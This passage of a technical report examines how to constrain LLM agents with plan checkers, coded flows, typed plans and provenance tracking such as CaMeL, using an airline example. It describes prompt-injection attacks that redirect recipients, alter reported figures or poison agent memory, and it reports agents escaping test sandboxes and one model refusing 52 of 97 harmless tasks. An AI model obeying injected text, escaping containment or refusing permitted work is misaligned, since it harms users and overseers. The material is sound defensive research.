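Several other research systems keep the checking outside the model. *VerAct*, by Nguyen, reports 28,080 test episodes with four models, in which a model proposed actions and a symbolic checker verified them. The system succeeded in 80.1% of episodes and broke no constraints, while guardrails that relied on generated code succeeded in 15.4%. Asking models to verify their own actions made performance 41% worse. Most of the errors came from confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic (33.5%). This fits the airline example, where ordinary code can easily subtract one time from another and compare the answer with 24. The 80.1% isn't comparable with Soteria's rates because the tasks differ.

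*VReAct* (2026), a much smaller study with a similar name, pairs simple deterministic checks with an optional model acting as judge. In 47 runs, the deterministic checks made eight of the nine corrections. The best version answered eight of ten questions and declined the other two, while versions without verification ran out of steps or tokens on all ten. Adding a planner made results worse, the opposite of what happened with Soteria. With so few runs, this could be chance, but a plan is also one more thing for a model to get wrong, and short question-answering tasks may not need one.

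SafeRun, the running planner, takes the most work away from the model, because its solver builds the whole schedule. The model can only call predefined functions, for example to set Tuesday as an easy run. The solver's rules include at most two intense sessions a week, never on consecutive days, and no single run longer than half the week's distance. The solver only produces schedules that satisfy the rules, so the system never has to reject a plan for breaking them. If the runner's wishes conflict with the rules, the system reports the conflict to the model, which can then revise its calls.

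*SafeRun* reports that every schedule made with the solver was safe across 400 combinations of runner and request and five models. When the models wrote their own planning code, 97.6% of schedules were safe, and when they only had the rules in their instructions, 79.1% were. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5 reached 99.8% from instructions alone and 100% with its own code, so the solver added almost no measurable safety for that model, but its guarantee would still hold if the company switched models. People wrote the rules by hand, and the test included only requests that a safe schedule could satisfy, so it doesn't show how the system handles other requests, such as a beginner insisting on a marathon in three weeks.

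Requests with no valid plan come up in factories too. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a production system in which a solver makes the plan and a model handles the conversation. If no plan exists, the solver returns a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and the model explains them and proposes a change to the factory's description of what its machines can do. A person has to approve the change before the solver tries again. This step is essential because a model that could edit the description by itself could make any plan valid. In tests, the model produced a concrete proposal in three of four cases with no valid plan.

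### Commands and coded flows in products

Commercial products tend to use a simpler division of work than Soteria's. People write the procedures in advance, and the model chooses one and fills in the blanks, so the system doesn't have to prove a new plan correct for each request.

Rasa, which makes software for building chatbots, sells a system of this kind called CALM. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes it. Developers write each task as a "flow", a list of steps and branches. The model can output only a few commands, such as those to start or cancel a flow, set a value, ask the user to clarify or hand over to a person. If a customer asks to send $55 to John, the model outputs one command to start the money-transfer flow and two more to set the recipient and the amount. The coded flow then checks that the account has enough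 money, asks for confirmation and makes the transfer.

Bocklisch and colleagues, who all worked at Rasa, compared CALM with the company's older approach, which sorts each message into a fixed category. On 71 test conversations about a bank account, CALM passed 95.8% and the older approach passed 47.9%. The developers used the same 71 conversations to guide development of both versions, and the tests vary what customers do but not how they word their messages. The result is therefore better evidence of how easy CALM is to build with than of how it performs with the public.

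Rasa is the only source for some of the stronger claims about its system. *Put Next-Gen AI Assistants in Production Today with CALM* (2023) promises "zero hallucination". That may be fair for the steps of a flow, which are code, but the model can still choose the wrong flow or set the wrong amount. Bocklisch and colleagues themselves warn that an optional feature, in which a model rewords the chatbot's fixed replies, may change their meaning. They also claim that prompt injection can't override the business logic, because no command can edit a flow. This is convincing for the flows themselves, but an attacker might still get the model to name a different recipient for a transfer.

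In the current product, one of the standard prompts in Rasa's *LLM Command Generators* instructs the model not to validate the values it extracts, because the system will do that later. A company that uses CALM therefore needs to write those validations. The same documentation describes a component that turns the older system's message categories into commands without a language model. If its commands conflict with the model's, the component's commands take precedence. By default, the model isn't called if the component has already started a flow.

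Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, takes a similar approach with Agent Script, a language for writing agents. According to *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* (Shrivastava, 2026), the company created the language because prompting a model to verify a customer before sharing order details doesn't guarantee that it will always verify the customer first. A script combines coded instructions, which run without a model, with prompt instructions, which call one. A compiler turns the script into a graph that Salesforce's servers follow.

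The most useful feature is a condition on when an action is available. In a bank-transfer example from Salesforce, the transfer action doesn't appear in the model's list of tools until code has validated the accounts, the amount and the limit. This is a precondition in the sense used in the table above, except that the model is never offered a forbidden action, so it never has to recover from a block. Salesforce advises developers not to let the model set the variable that makes the action available, since the model could then bypass the validation.

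Its documentation also describes ways to get this wrong. An action stays available after it has run unless the developer closes the gate, so a model may call it repeatedly and could, for example, make the same transfer twice. Code in the block that runs after the model's reasoning never executes if an earlier action is set to display its output directly, so a safety check placed there would sometimes not run.

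All of this is Salesforce's own account of its design, including the claim that agents follow the coded path every time. Customers can verify some of it, because Salesforce has released the compiler and development tools as open source, but not the software that runs the graph and enforces the gates. Lock-in is also a risk. heise online's *AI rules instead of black box* notes that a related Salesforce product for controlling agents remains closely tied to Salesforce's infrastructure and script format.

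Salesforce also has a product where a model writes the procedure itself. *How Agentforce Achieved Accurate Flow Generation Across 461 Billion Monthly Executions* reports that Salesforce's engineers replaced specially trained models with a restricted language and staged checks for turning plain English into workflows, and that accuracy improved. This too is only the vendor's claim. Like He and colleagues, the engineers chose to limit what the model can write and then check it.

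### What a narrow language cannot express

The airline benchmark's actions can't carry out a reasonable request to move two of the four people on a booking to a different flight. The actions can change a booking's flights but can't split the booking, and a rule forbids changing the number of passengers. The model therefore can't write a plan for this request, however well it understands it. The best available result is a quick handover to staff, and the worst is a valid plan for a similar change, such as moving all four people.

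Some rules don't fit either. Soteria's rules cover tool calls, so they can't stop an agent from telling a passenger that a refund is on its way when it isn't. To guard against that, the airline would have to use fixed replies or check the text with another method, which would probably be less reliable.

Rules that require judgement are harder still. If the airline may waive a fee after a family death, code can require a document and cap the amount, but it can't decide whether a rambling message describes a bereavement. For such cases, Soteria's language has an action that sends a question to a model and checks the answer against a stated condition. In the example by He and colleagues, a model picks flights and the code confirms that each has enough seats for everyone, but the chosen flights could still have a terrible connection.

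Commercial products have added similar open-ended steps. Rasa's flows can now include autonomous steps, which Rasa's *Flow Steps* describes as steps in which a secondary agent chooses its own tools. These agents run only from within a flow, and Rasa's *Overview* still listed them as a beta feature. In the most open version, the agent decides when it has finished, according to Rasa's *ReAct Sub Agents*. Rasa (2025) recommends fixed steps for clear processes and autonomous ones for helping customers explore their options. That advice is sensible if exploring can't change anything. An agent that only searches for flights needs little supervision, but one that can also book them brings back the problem that the flows were meant to solve. The safest arrangement is to give the open-ended step only read-only tools and return its suggestion to the coded flow as a typed value.

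The airline can decide how many actions to include in its plan language by counting the requests that the language can't express. If one in ten of the 4,000 daily free-text requests has no valid plan, staff must handle 400 a day, which takes 40 hours at six minutes each. If half of those are requests to split a booking, adding a "split" action would save 20 hours a day. The new action would also need its own contract and several new rules, such as one to stop a plan from leaving a child alone on a booking, and someone would have to anticipate that case before a family requested it.

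## Catching plans that are valid but wrong

A plan checker compares a plan with the airline's rules, but the rules don't include what a particular passenger wants. If the model misreads a request, it can write a plan that passes every check but does something the passenger never asked for.

### The right action on the wrong booking

Suppose a passenger booked two trips to Denver this morning, one for June 3 and one for June 13. She asks the airline to cancel the June 13 trip. The model looks up both bookings, then writes a plan that cancels the June 3 trip.

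| Check | Result for the June 3 booking |
|---|---|
| The plan fits the schema | Pass: the booking number is text and the reason is on the list |
| The booking exists | Pass |
| The passenger has flown no part of the trip | Pass |
| She booked within the last 24 hours | Pass: three hours ago |
| The booking number matches an earlier lookup | Pass: the model looked up both |
| Afterwards, the booking's status is "cancelled" | Pass |

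These checks cover all the cancellation rules that He et al. wrote in Soteria. The June 13 booking would give the same results, and more cancellation rules wouldn't help, because the airline allows both cancellations. The only evidence of which trip she meant is in her message, which only the model reads.

In Soteria's airline results, 6 of 50 tasks failed with Claude Opus 4.6 and 20 of 50 with GPT-5.4-mini. No run broke a rule, so the rules permitted all of these failures. The counts are an upper bound on valid but wrong plans, because an agent can also fail by stopping early and some of the failures may not be mistakes. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines ambiguous policies that make agents appear to be at fault. Under one airline clause, an agent "can offer" a certificate after a delay. Offering one and not offering one both comply, but a test that accepts only one outcome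 would count the other as a failure.

### How often models mistranslate

The most direct measurements come from work with PDDL, a formal language for describing a starting state and a goal so that a conventional planner can work out the steps. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from mid-2025 the same 90 goals. Colleagues at their company wrote the goals in everyday English, and more than half came from people who had never used PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available objects and properties, so the right answer to those was to decline.

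The models answered correctly between 92% (GPT-4.1) and 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the time. The published percentages imply about 33 errors in 540 answers, only one of them a syntax error. In 18 cases, or 6.7% of those where a model should have declined, it wrote a goal for a request that PDDL couldn't express in that setting. This happened more often with an earlier prompt, before Balyo and colleagues listed reasons why a goal might be impossible, including ambiguity.

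At that rate, if the airline's plan language didn't cover 400 requests a day, about 27 of them would lead to a plan for something other than what was requested.

Newer models make fewer mistakes on simple tasks. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing the starting state as well as the goal. Each answer had to pass a parser, a check against the domain's vocabulary, a planner, a plan validator and a second model acting as critic. On a benchmark called Planetarium, without worked examples, all 59 of GPT-5.5's completed answers passed, but four differed in meaning from the reference answer. All 60 of Claude Opus 4.7's answers passed and had the right meaning. The much lower accuracy in the review by Dantas and colleagues is therefore out of date for tasks like these.

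The descriptions in this benchmark are more formal than passengers' emails, though. The results are also much less clear for problems that involve time and quantities, where GPT-5.5 passed the checks 98% of the time but matched the structure of the reference answer only 7%. Two different descriptions can define the same task, so many of the mismatches may be harmless, and the true error rate is unknown.

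### Wrong values are the hardest errors to remove

In *Intent Engine*, Islam and Calheiros (2026) studied requests about where to run a program, such as a request to run it "at the edge" (on a nearby device instead of in a distant data centre) with storage use below 45%. Their system uses a model to extract the constraints, looks up current measurements for phrases like "lowest memory use", and checks the result against a schema. They tested it on 521 valid requests and 195 invalid ones. A model wrote 500 of these 716 requests to add variety.

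They scored the valid requests with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the system's constraints that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct constraints that the system found. If *TP* is the number of correct constraints in the output, *FP* the number of incorrect ones and *FN* the number missing, then

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

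A constraint counts as correct only if its type, metric, comparison, value and unit all match. For example, if a passenger's request has four details and the model gets only the date wrong, then *TP* = 3, *FP* = 1 and *FN* = 1. F1 is 0.75, even though the passenger ends up on the wrong flight.

| Method, using GPT-4.1 mini where it needs a model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Instructions only (zero-shot prompting) | 0.331 |
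| Instructions only, told to think step by step | 0.585 |
| Rule-based parser, no model | 0.666 |
| Instructions and worked examples (few-shot prompting) | 0.751 |
| Worked examples, told to think step by step | 0.758 |
| Intent Engine | 0.941 |

The parser's score is encouraging for a fallback path because its rules were general and not fitted to this dataset. It also took less than a millisecond, while Intent Engine typically took 2.35 seconds. But if the parser's precision and recall were about equal, a third of its constraints were wrong, which is too many to act on without confirmation.

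The parser's lead over zero-shot prompting is probably weak evidence of how well models understand requests. All three models in the study scored about 0.33 with instructions only, and telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think step by step raised its score to 0.794. The strict scoring may have penalised errors in format and units more than misunderstandings.

Intent Engine was much better at reducing invalid output than wrong values. It cut the share of responses with an unsupported constraint from 30.5% under zero-shot prompting to 0.8%, and the share that broke the schema from 10.1% to 0.4%. The share with a wrong or missing value fell less, from 19.6% to 7.7%.

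Islam and Calheiros also fed the constraints to a program that picks a machine, using 399 requests that at least one machine could satisfy. With ordinary prompting, the program found no suitable machine for about 30% of requests, and Intent Engine reduced this to 0.8%. These failures are easy to notice because nothing runs. The program picked a wrong machine without reporting an error for six or seven requests (1.5% to 1.8%) with ordinary prompting and five (1.3%) with Intent Engine. An airline that judged such a system by its error messages would see a large improvement even if the system cancelled the wrong trip for almost as many passengers as before.

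### Repairs that drop a requirement

Sending a rejected plan back to the model can produce a plan that is valid but wrong. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models plan missions for groups of machines. In one mission, two trucks drive to their destinations in parallel, staying at least a metre apart, and a robotic arm then unloads them. A solver looks for movements that carry out the plan. If the solver fails, the model receives the reason and revises the plan.

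The trucks' direct routes cross, and both trucks would reach the crossing at the same time. One good repair sends them by longer routes that keep them about seven metres apart. But models sometimes made the second truck wait until the first had arrived. The trucks then no longer move in parallel, yet the plan is safe and the solver accepts it, so the model gets no further error message. Dai and colleagues found these failures by using scripts and manual inspection to compare the results with the original mission.

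In their worked example, both trucks must also arrive within 20 seconds. Driving the direct routes one after the other would take about 28 seconds, so the solver would reject that repair. A separate written constraint can therefore protect a requirement that would otherwise exist only in the plan's structure, as long as the model can't rewrite the constraint during the repair.

With GPT-5, the solver found movements in 128 of 140 runs, but in five of those 128, about 4%, the movements did not do what the mission asked. Four of the five came from the two hardest missions in a single household scene, so the rate of such errors probably varies a lot between tasks.

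Rosa and colleagues found that repairs could also do harm. On one set of problems, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's answers that matched the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7% after repair.

The airline's plan checker could have the same effect. If a passenger asks for a Friday flight in business class and a rule blocks the first plan, the model might get the next one accepted by booking economy. Ordinary code can compare the two typed plans and show the passenger what changed.

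### Five remedies

No single remedy catches every error of this kind, and several work only if a person pays attention.

| Remedy | Wrong booking | Refund far too large | Dropped requirement | Needs a person's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the plan back in fixed wording | Yes, if the passenger reads it | Unlikely, as the passenger gains | Only if the passenger notices the gap | Yes |
| Ask when a request is ambiguous | Yes, if the system detects the ambiguity | No | No | Yes, to answer |
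| Translate twice and compare | If the translations differ | If the translations differ | If the translations differ | Only to settle differences |
| Limit amounts | No | Yes | No | No |
| Delay irreversible steps | Yes, if someone notices in time | If staff review large refunds | If someone notices in time | Yes |

The system can read the plan back to the passenger before carrying it out. Code should write the question by filling in a template from the plan and the booking record, such as "Cancel Boston to Denver, June 3, one passenger, $310?" If the model writes the question, it may say June 13 when the plan contains the booking number for the June 3 flight. The dates and cities matter more than the booking number because few passengers know their booking numbers by heart.

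Soteria's strict mode prepares a call with all its arguments filled in and runs it only after a separate approval step. That step is a natural place to check whether a valid plan is also the right one.

It is uncertain how many errors a read-back would catch. Rosa and colleagues suggest explaining the formal version back to the user, and Islam and Calheiros advise inspecting the output before critical placements, but neither group tested its suggestion. Suppose 1% of the airline's 4,000 daily free-text requests lead to a valid but wrong plan, which is 40 a day. If 80% of the affected passengers spot the mistake, eight wrong plans go ahead. If the airline asks for confirmation so often that only 40% still read the question and spot the mistake, 24 go ahead. The airline should therefore ask only before steps that are hard to reverse.

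**Asking when a request is ambiguous.** Balyo and colleagues' prompt tells the model to decline ambiguous goals. Intent Engine correctly rejected 192 of 195 invalid requests, some of which were ambiguous. But this approach doesn't catch a model that misreads "13th" as "3rd", because the model won't flag the request as ambiguous.

Code can detect some cases by itself. The model can output a description of the booking, such as "Denver, June", which is then used to search the database. If exactly one booking matches, the plan continues, and if two match, the system asks the passenger which one. Passengers are less likely to answer this question carelessly than a yes-or-no question, because they have to choose.

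**Translating twice.** Dai and colleagues had the model write a plan and, separately, a list of timing constraints. An algorithm then looked for contradictions and reported one only if every possible timing of the plan would break a constraint. In the truck mission, the algorithm caught a first draft in which the arm started unloading while the trucks were still driving. Without this comparison and the accompanying syntax check, GPT-5's success rate fell from 87.9% to 73.6%. The other two models' success rates fell by less than three percentage points.

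Comparing two translations of a request can miss an error, because one model may misread the request the same way twice. If each translation is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, at most 0.25% of requests get two matching wrong translations. If half of the errors are shared, at least 2.5% do.

Having a model judge the translation may not work well either. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13, about as many as they would with random guessing. The critic accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones. A stronger model would probably do better than the small one they used.

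A check that uses simple rules is less likely to share the model's mistakes. For the Denver trips, a few lines of code could look for dates in the passenger's message, find "13th", and stop a plan that cancels a trip on the 3rd. This would catch the error even if the passenger never read a confirmation, but it would also raise false alarms, for example when a message mentions the new date of the wedding. The system should therefore respond to a mismatch by asking a question instead of refusing.

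**Limiting amounts.** Limits reduce the damage from a wrong plan, though they don't reveal that it is wrong. They apply every time, even when no one is monitoring the system. The airline can cap each refund at the price the passenger paid. He et al. include several limits in their rules, such as keeping the number of running copies of a program between 0 and 500. Another rule requires any database command that deletes rows to state a condition for choosing them. This prevents a command with no condition from emptying a whole table, but a command that deletes the wrong customer's rows still passes.

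**Delaying irreversible steps.** The airline could hold a cancelled seat for an hour and email the passenger a fixed-wording notice with an "undo" link. This gives her a second chance to spot the mistake, perhaps when she is less hurried. The airline should count its 24-hour limit from her request, so that the delay doesn't take away her right to cancel. It has to keep the seat off sale for that hour, which matters little for a flight next month but can lose a sale on one leaving this afternoon.

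## Limiting what a misled model can do

A model can write a wrong plan by mistake, as it did when it cancelled the wrong Denver trip. It can also write one because someone hid instructions in a text it read, or because training left it with a goal that its developers didn't intend. Containment means limiting the damage in all three cases. It has to work before anyone notices a problem and disables the model.

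### A limit that holds whatever the model writes

Suppose the model can affect the airline's systems only through typed plans, and let Π be the set of plans that the checker accepts in a given conversation. The worst possible loss is

$$L_{\max}=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\text{loss}(\pi)$$

The developers fix the set Π from which the model picks its plan π, so they can work out the worst possible loss without knowing why the model might go wrong or which model they will use next year.

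For example, a logged-in passenger booked two trips this morning for $310 each. The checker accepts only her own booking numbers and caps each refund at the price paid, and the refund action always pays the original card. If hostile text completely controls the model's output, the airline might cancel both trips and return $620 to her card. She would lose her trips, but the attacker would gain nothing and no other passenger would be affected.

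Small losses can still add up. If the same text reached 400 passengers like her, the airline would cancel 800 trips and refund $248,000. So it also needs a limit across conversations, such as having staff handle refunds once the day's total reaches twice its usual level.

The calculation only covers harm that passes through the checker, so it leaves out anything the model writes to passengers in its own words.

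### Why a list of permitted actions is not enough

The attacker gains nothing in this example because the refund action has no argument for the recipient. If the action took an account number, hostile text could change the account without changing any of the plan's steps. A checker that looked only at the names and order of the actions would accept the altered plan.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes nine ways in which prompt injections differ. One is whether they aim to change which actions an agent takes, or only the arguments of those actions or the wording of the answer.

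An obvious remedy is to accept an important argument only if it appears in the user's request. *CapLite* (2026) does roughly this to defend small language models. Without the argument check, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded (1.4%), with at least one success on each of the eight models. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose by 5.6 percentage points. Fixing the plan in advance therefore stopped most of the attacks alone. The 1.4% may understate the danger, though, since Chang and colleagues point out that most benchmarks contain relatively few attacks that change only the content of an action.

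This remedy is too strict for many agents. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted 57 tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, by how much the user had specified. The user had fully specified only 17. In 36, the agent had to find at least one detail elsewhere, such as the payee on a bill. In the other four, the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An agent that refused all outside values would fail most of these tasks.

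### How CaMeL tracks where values come from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced at Google DeepMind in 2025, lets outside values into a plan but records where each one came from. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
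2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an email or a web page, the interpreter passes the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and returns its answer as structured data, such as a single email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
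5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies it.

In an example adapted from Nikolaou and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm". The privileged model writes a three-line program before any part of the system has read the channel.

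| Line of the program | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Read the channel | Everyone's messages | Untrusted, because other people wrote them |
| Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address | One email address | Untrusted, because it came from the messages |
| Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address | Recipient and text | Recipient untrusted, text trusted |

Suppose someone posts a message in the channel with hidden instructions to send the company's files to an outsider. The privileged model never reads the message, so the program still has the same three lines, none of which opens a file. The quarantined model does read it and may well be misled, but it can return only an email address, so the most the attacker can achieve is a wrong address. The policy on the third line then denies the call because the recipient came from untrusted text.

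The policy also denies the call when the address is Bob's, because the label only shows where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The developers could let the user approve the address on screen, but a better solution is for the plan to look Bob up in a company directory that the policy treats as trusted, since this doesn't depend on the user checking the address carefully.

The labels that record who may read each piece of data protect secrets. If the message to Bob included notes from a private file, a policy could block it unless Bob was allowed to read that file.

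CaMeL protects the airline only partly, because it trusts the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a paper from a security start-up, lists this as the first gap in CaMeL's protection. CaMeL would help if a passenger forwarded a hotel's email and asked the airline to move her flight to match. But when the passenger is the attacker, the airline has to rely on the limits in the refund example: her own bookings, the price paid and the original card.

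### Checking the labels before anything runs

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a plan may do half its work before a policy stops it. CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks the whole program first, much as Soteria does with its rules. It gives each value one of four ranks, from "trusted" through "user" and "untrusted" to "quarantined". A computed value takes the highest rank among its inputs:

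$$\text{rank}(f(x_1,\dots,x_n))=\max_i\,\text{rank}(x_i)$$

CaMeLoT then turns the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every step it could take next. A standard verification tool searches the map for violations of rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send message}\Rightarrow\text{recipient trusted})$$

where **AG** means "at every step of every path". In Bob's case, the tool finds the violation on the third line before the system has opened the channel. The privileged model receives the path that broke the rule and can revise the program, for example to use the directory.

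This approach covered 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The others depend on facts known only while the program runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about what must happen later, such as closing or escalating every security ticket, which CaMeL's policies can't easily express. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose mostly rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test shows what kinds of rules CaMeLoT adds but gives little evidence of how often they matter.

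Both systems also ran 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. In 22 tasks, both allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. They agreed on 59 of the other 75, accepting 42 plans and blocking 17. CaMeL blocked another nine that CaMeLoT accepted, so it stopped 26 of the 97 tasks in total.

### What the protection costs

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL with its original policies on banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks. They used 389 combinations of a task and an attacker's goal, with attacks that adapt to the system. The first pair of columns shows utility without an attack, which is the share of tasks completed as the user wanted.

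| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL were all in the travel tasks. Adapting the attacks barely helped against CaMeL, because rewording a text doesn't change where it came from. Defences that look for suspicious wording did much worse. With GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped every attack in the benchmark's fixed set but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones.

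A low rate of successful attacks means little by itself, since attacks also fail against an agent that does nothing. Ma et al. left CaMeL out of their tests on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, because it would have needed many new policies. They note that AgentDyn's creators had already tested CaMeL on the benchmark, where it stopped every attack but completed no tasks.

Stronger models lose less. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo to systems in which one agent delegates work to others. They tested each model and arrangement on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack cases, with all of CaMeL's policies switched off so only the separation between plan and data protected the agents.

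| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, CaMeL on each agent | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (utility on 45 tasks without refusals) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

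Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test. If refusals count as failures, its utility falls from 69.1% to 53.6% with CaMeL.

The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent copied text from an outside source into its message to another agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with a version called multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data separately and checks that no outside data enters the instructions. No attacks succeeded against it. They describe the further loss of utility as modest, which is fair for Fable 5, whose utility didn't change. But GPT-5.5 lost another seven points, and GPT-4.1 lost about a third of its remaining utility, falling from 38.1% to 24.7%.

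With CaMeL, GPT-5.5 lost 13 points of utility on this benchmark and gained no measurable protection, because it already had a perfect security score without a defence. That score probably reflects the benchmark's attacks more than the model's robustness. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A bank needs those checks, because separating plan from data doesn't stop hostile text from changing the recipient of a payment.

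The third evaluation is much smaller. Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo cases on which GPT-5.6-Luna resisted every attack without help, and generated 40 variants meant to change only the content of an expected action or answer. They then compared several defences on the variants.

| Defence | Successful attacks | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | Not stated in the text |
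| CaMeL | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| PromptArmor, a model that removes suspicious instructions | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

One attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor, but with 40 cases that gap could easily be chance. The 95% intervals run from about 0.4% to 13% for CaMeL and from 3% to 20% for PromptArmor. The gap in completed tasks is too large to be chance. PromptArmor looks like the better choice for an assistant whose worst mistake is a wrong calendar entry. However, Chang and colleagues didn't adapt their attacks to each defence, and PromptArmor might have done worse if they had.

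In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the lost utility came from writing the plan before seeing any data. If a passenger asks the assistant to do whatever the hotel's email requires, the privileged model can't write the steps, because it isn't allowed to read the email. An ordinary agent would read it and continue with the task. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

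Whether CaMeL is worth the extra staff work depends on the model and on how common attacks are. Suppose the rates that Ma and colleagues measured applied to the airline's 4,000 daily free-text requests, and 40 of those requests involved hostile text from a third party. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL would leave staff about 1,190 more requests a day, or 119 hours of work, and prevent one successful attack every two days. With GPT-4o-mini, it would add 162 hours of staff work a day and prevent 21 successful attacks. If the airline has already capped refunds and fixed where they go, CaMeL is probably not worth the extra work with Claude Haiku 4.5.

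A narrower option is to track only the arguments that could cause serious harm. ROPE, a system that shares several authors with AutoDojo, blocks a call when one of these arguments comes from untrusted content. With GPT-4o-mini, its utility was 59.6%, more than twice CaMeL's, but 4.4% of adaptive attacks succeeded.

### What can still go wrong

A misled model can do harm through permitted actions or just by giving a wrong answer. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of an invoice, and hostile text in the invoice makes the agent report a total of $50 instead of $500. The plan is correct and there is no payment to block, but the user may then pay the wrong amount. If a structured record exists, code can copy figures like this from it, so that no model has to read them from the text.

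A policy can also label the wrong source as trusted. If a company treats all internal email as trusted, a dishonest employee can get around the policy. An agent's long-term memory creates a similar problem, because hostile text that the agent saves may be labelled as trusted when the agent reads it later. A system with long-term memory should store the trust labels along with the text.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can miss what a value reveals when the program skips a step, and that it doesn't cover the loop that retries failed plans. Their own system, LLMbda, has computer-checked proofs that its labels track information correctly. On the banking tasks, its utility was about the same as CaMeL's without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proofs don't cover whether developers labelled the right sources as trusted, so people still have to review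 that.

Every tool needs a policy, and Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. This is another reason to keep the list of actions short.

Some agents have no such list. A programming agent typically writes and runs its own commands, and a single command can read a file, install a program or contact another computer. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents of this kind, each with one tool that runs any command. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of cases on average, with rates from 3.2% to 41.9% depending on the model.

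These agents have to be limited by controlling which files, passwords and network addresses are available on the computer they run on. This is harder to get right than a list of four airline actions, and in 2026 AI companies disclosed that agents had left the test environments meant to contain them. A company can reduce the risk by giving the agent a copy of the code on a machine with no customer data or passwords. A separate program, limited to a short list of actions, can then move approved changes to the live system.

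## Building the rule-based path

The limits described so far apply while the model is running. When it is down, or when the airline has turned it off, passengers need a way to cancel a booking that doesn't rely on a model at any point between them and the booking database.

### Keeping only the critical requirements

A system's critical requirements are the ones it must meet even when everything else fails. The lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* use power steering as an example. Easy steering is desirable, but a driver must still be able to steer when the power fails, so the backup is a plain mechanical linkage.

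For the airline, the critical jobs are cancelling within 24 hours of booking and changing a flight that leaves today. Each extra feature adds cases to test. A basic cancellation form depends on three yes-or-no questions: whether the passenger has flown any part of the trip, whether 24 hours have passed, and whether the booking is still active. That makes eight cases. Adding separate rules for four fare classes and the option to cancel for part of a group raises the total to 64.

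Better programming doesn't remove those cases. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum distinguish the complexity of a program from "problem complexity", the complexity of the simplest complete version of the application. Only dropping requirements reduces problem complexity.

The form then works in six steps.

1. The passenger enters a booking number and surname.
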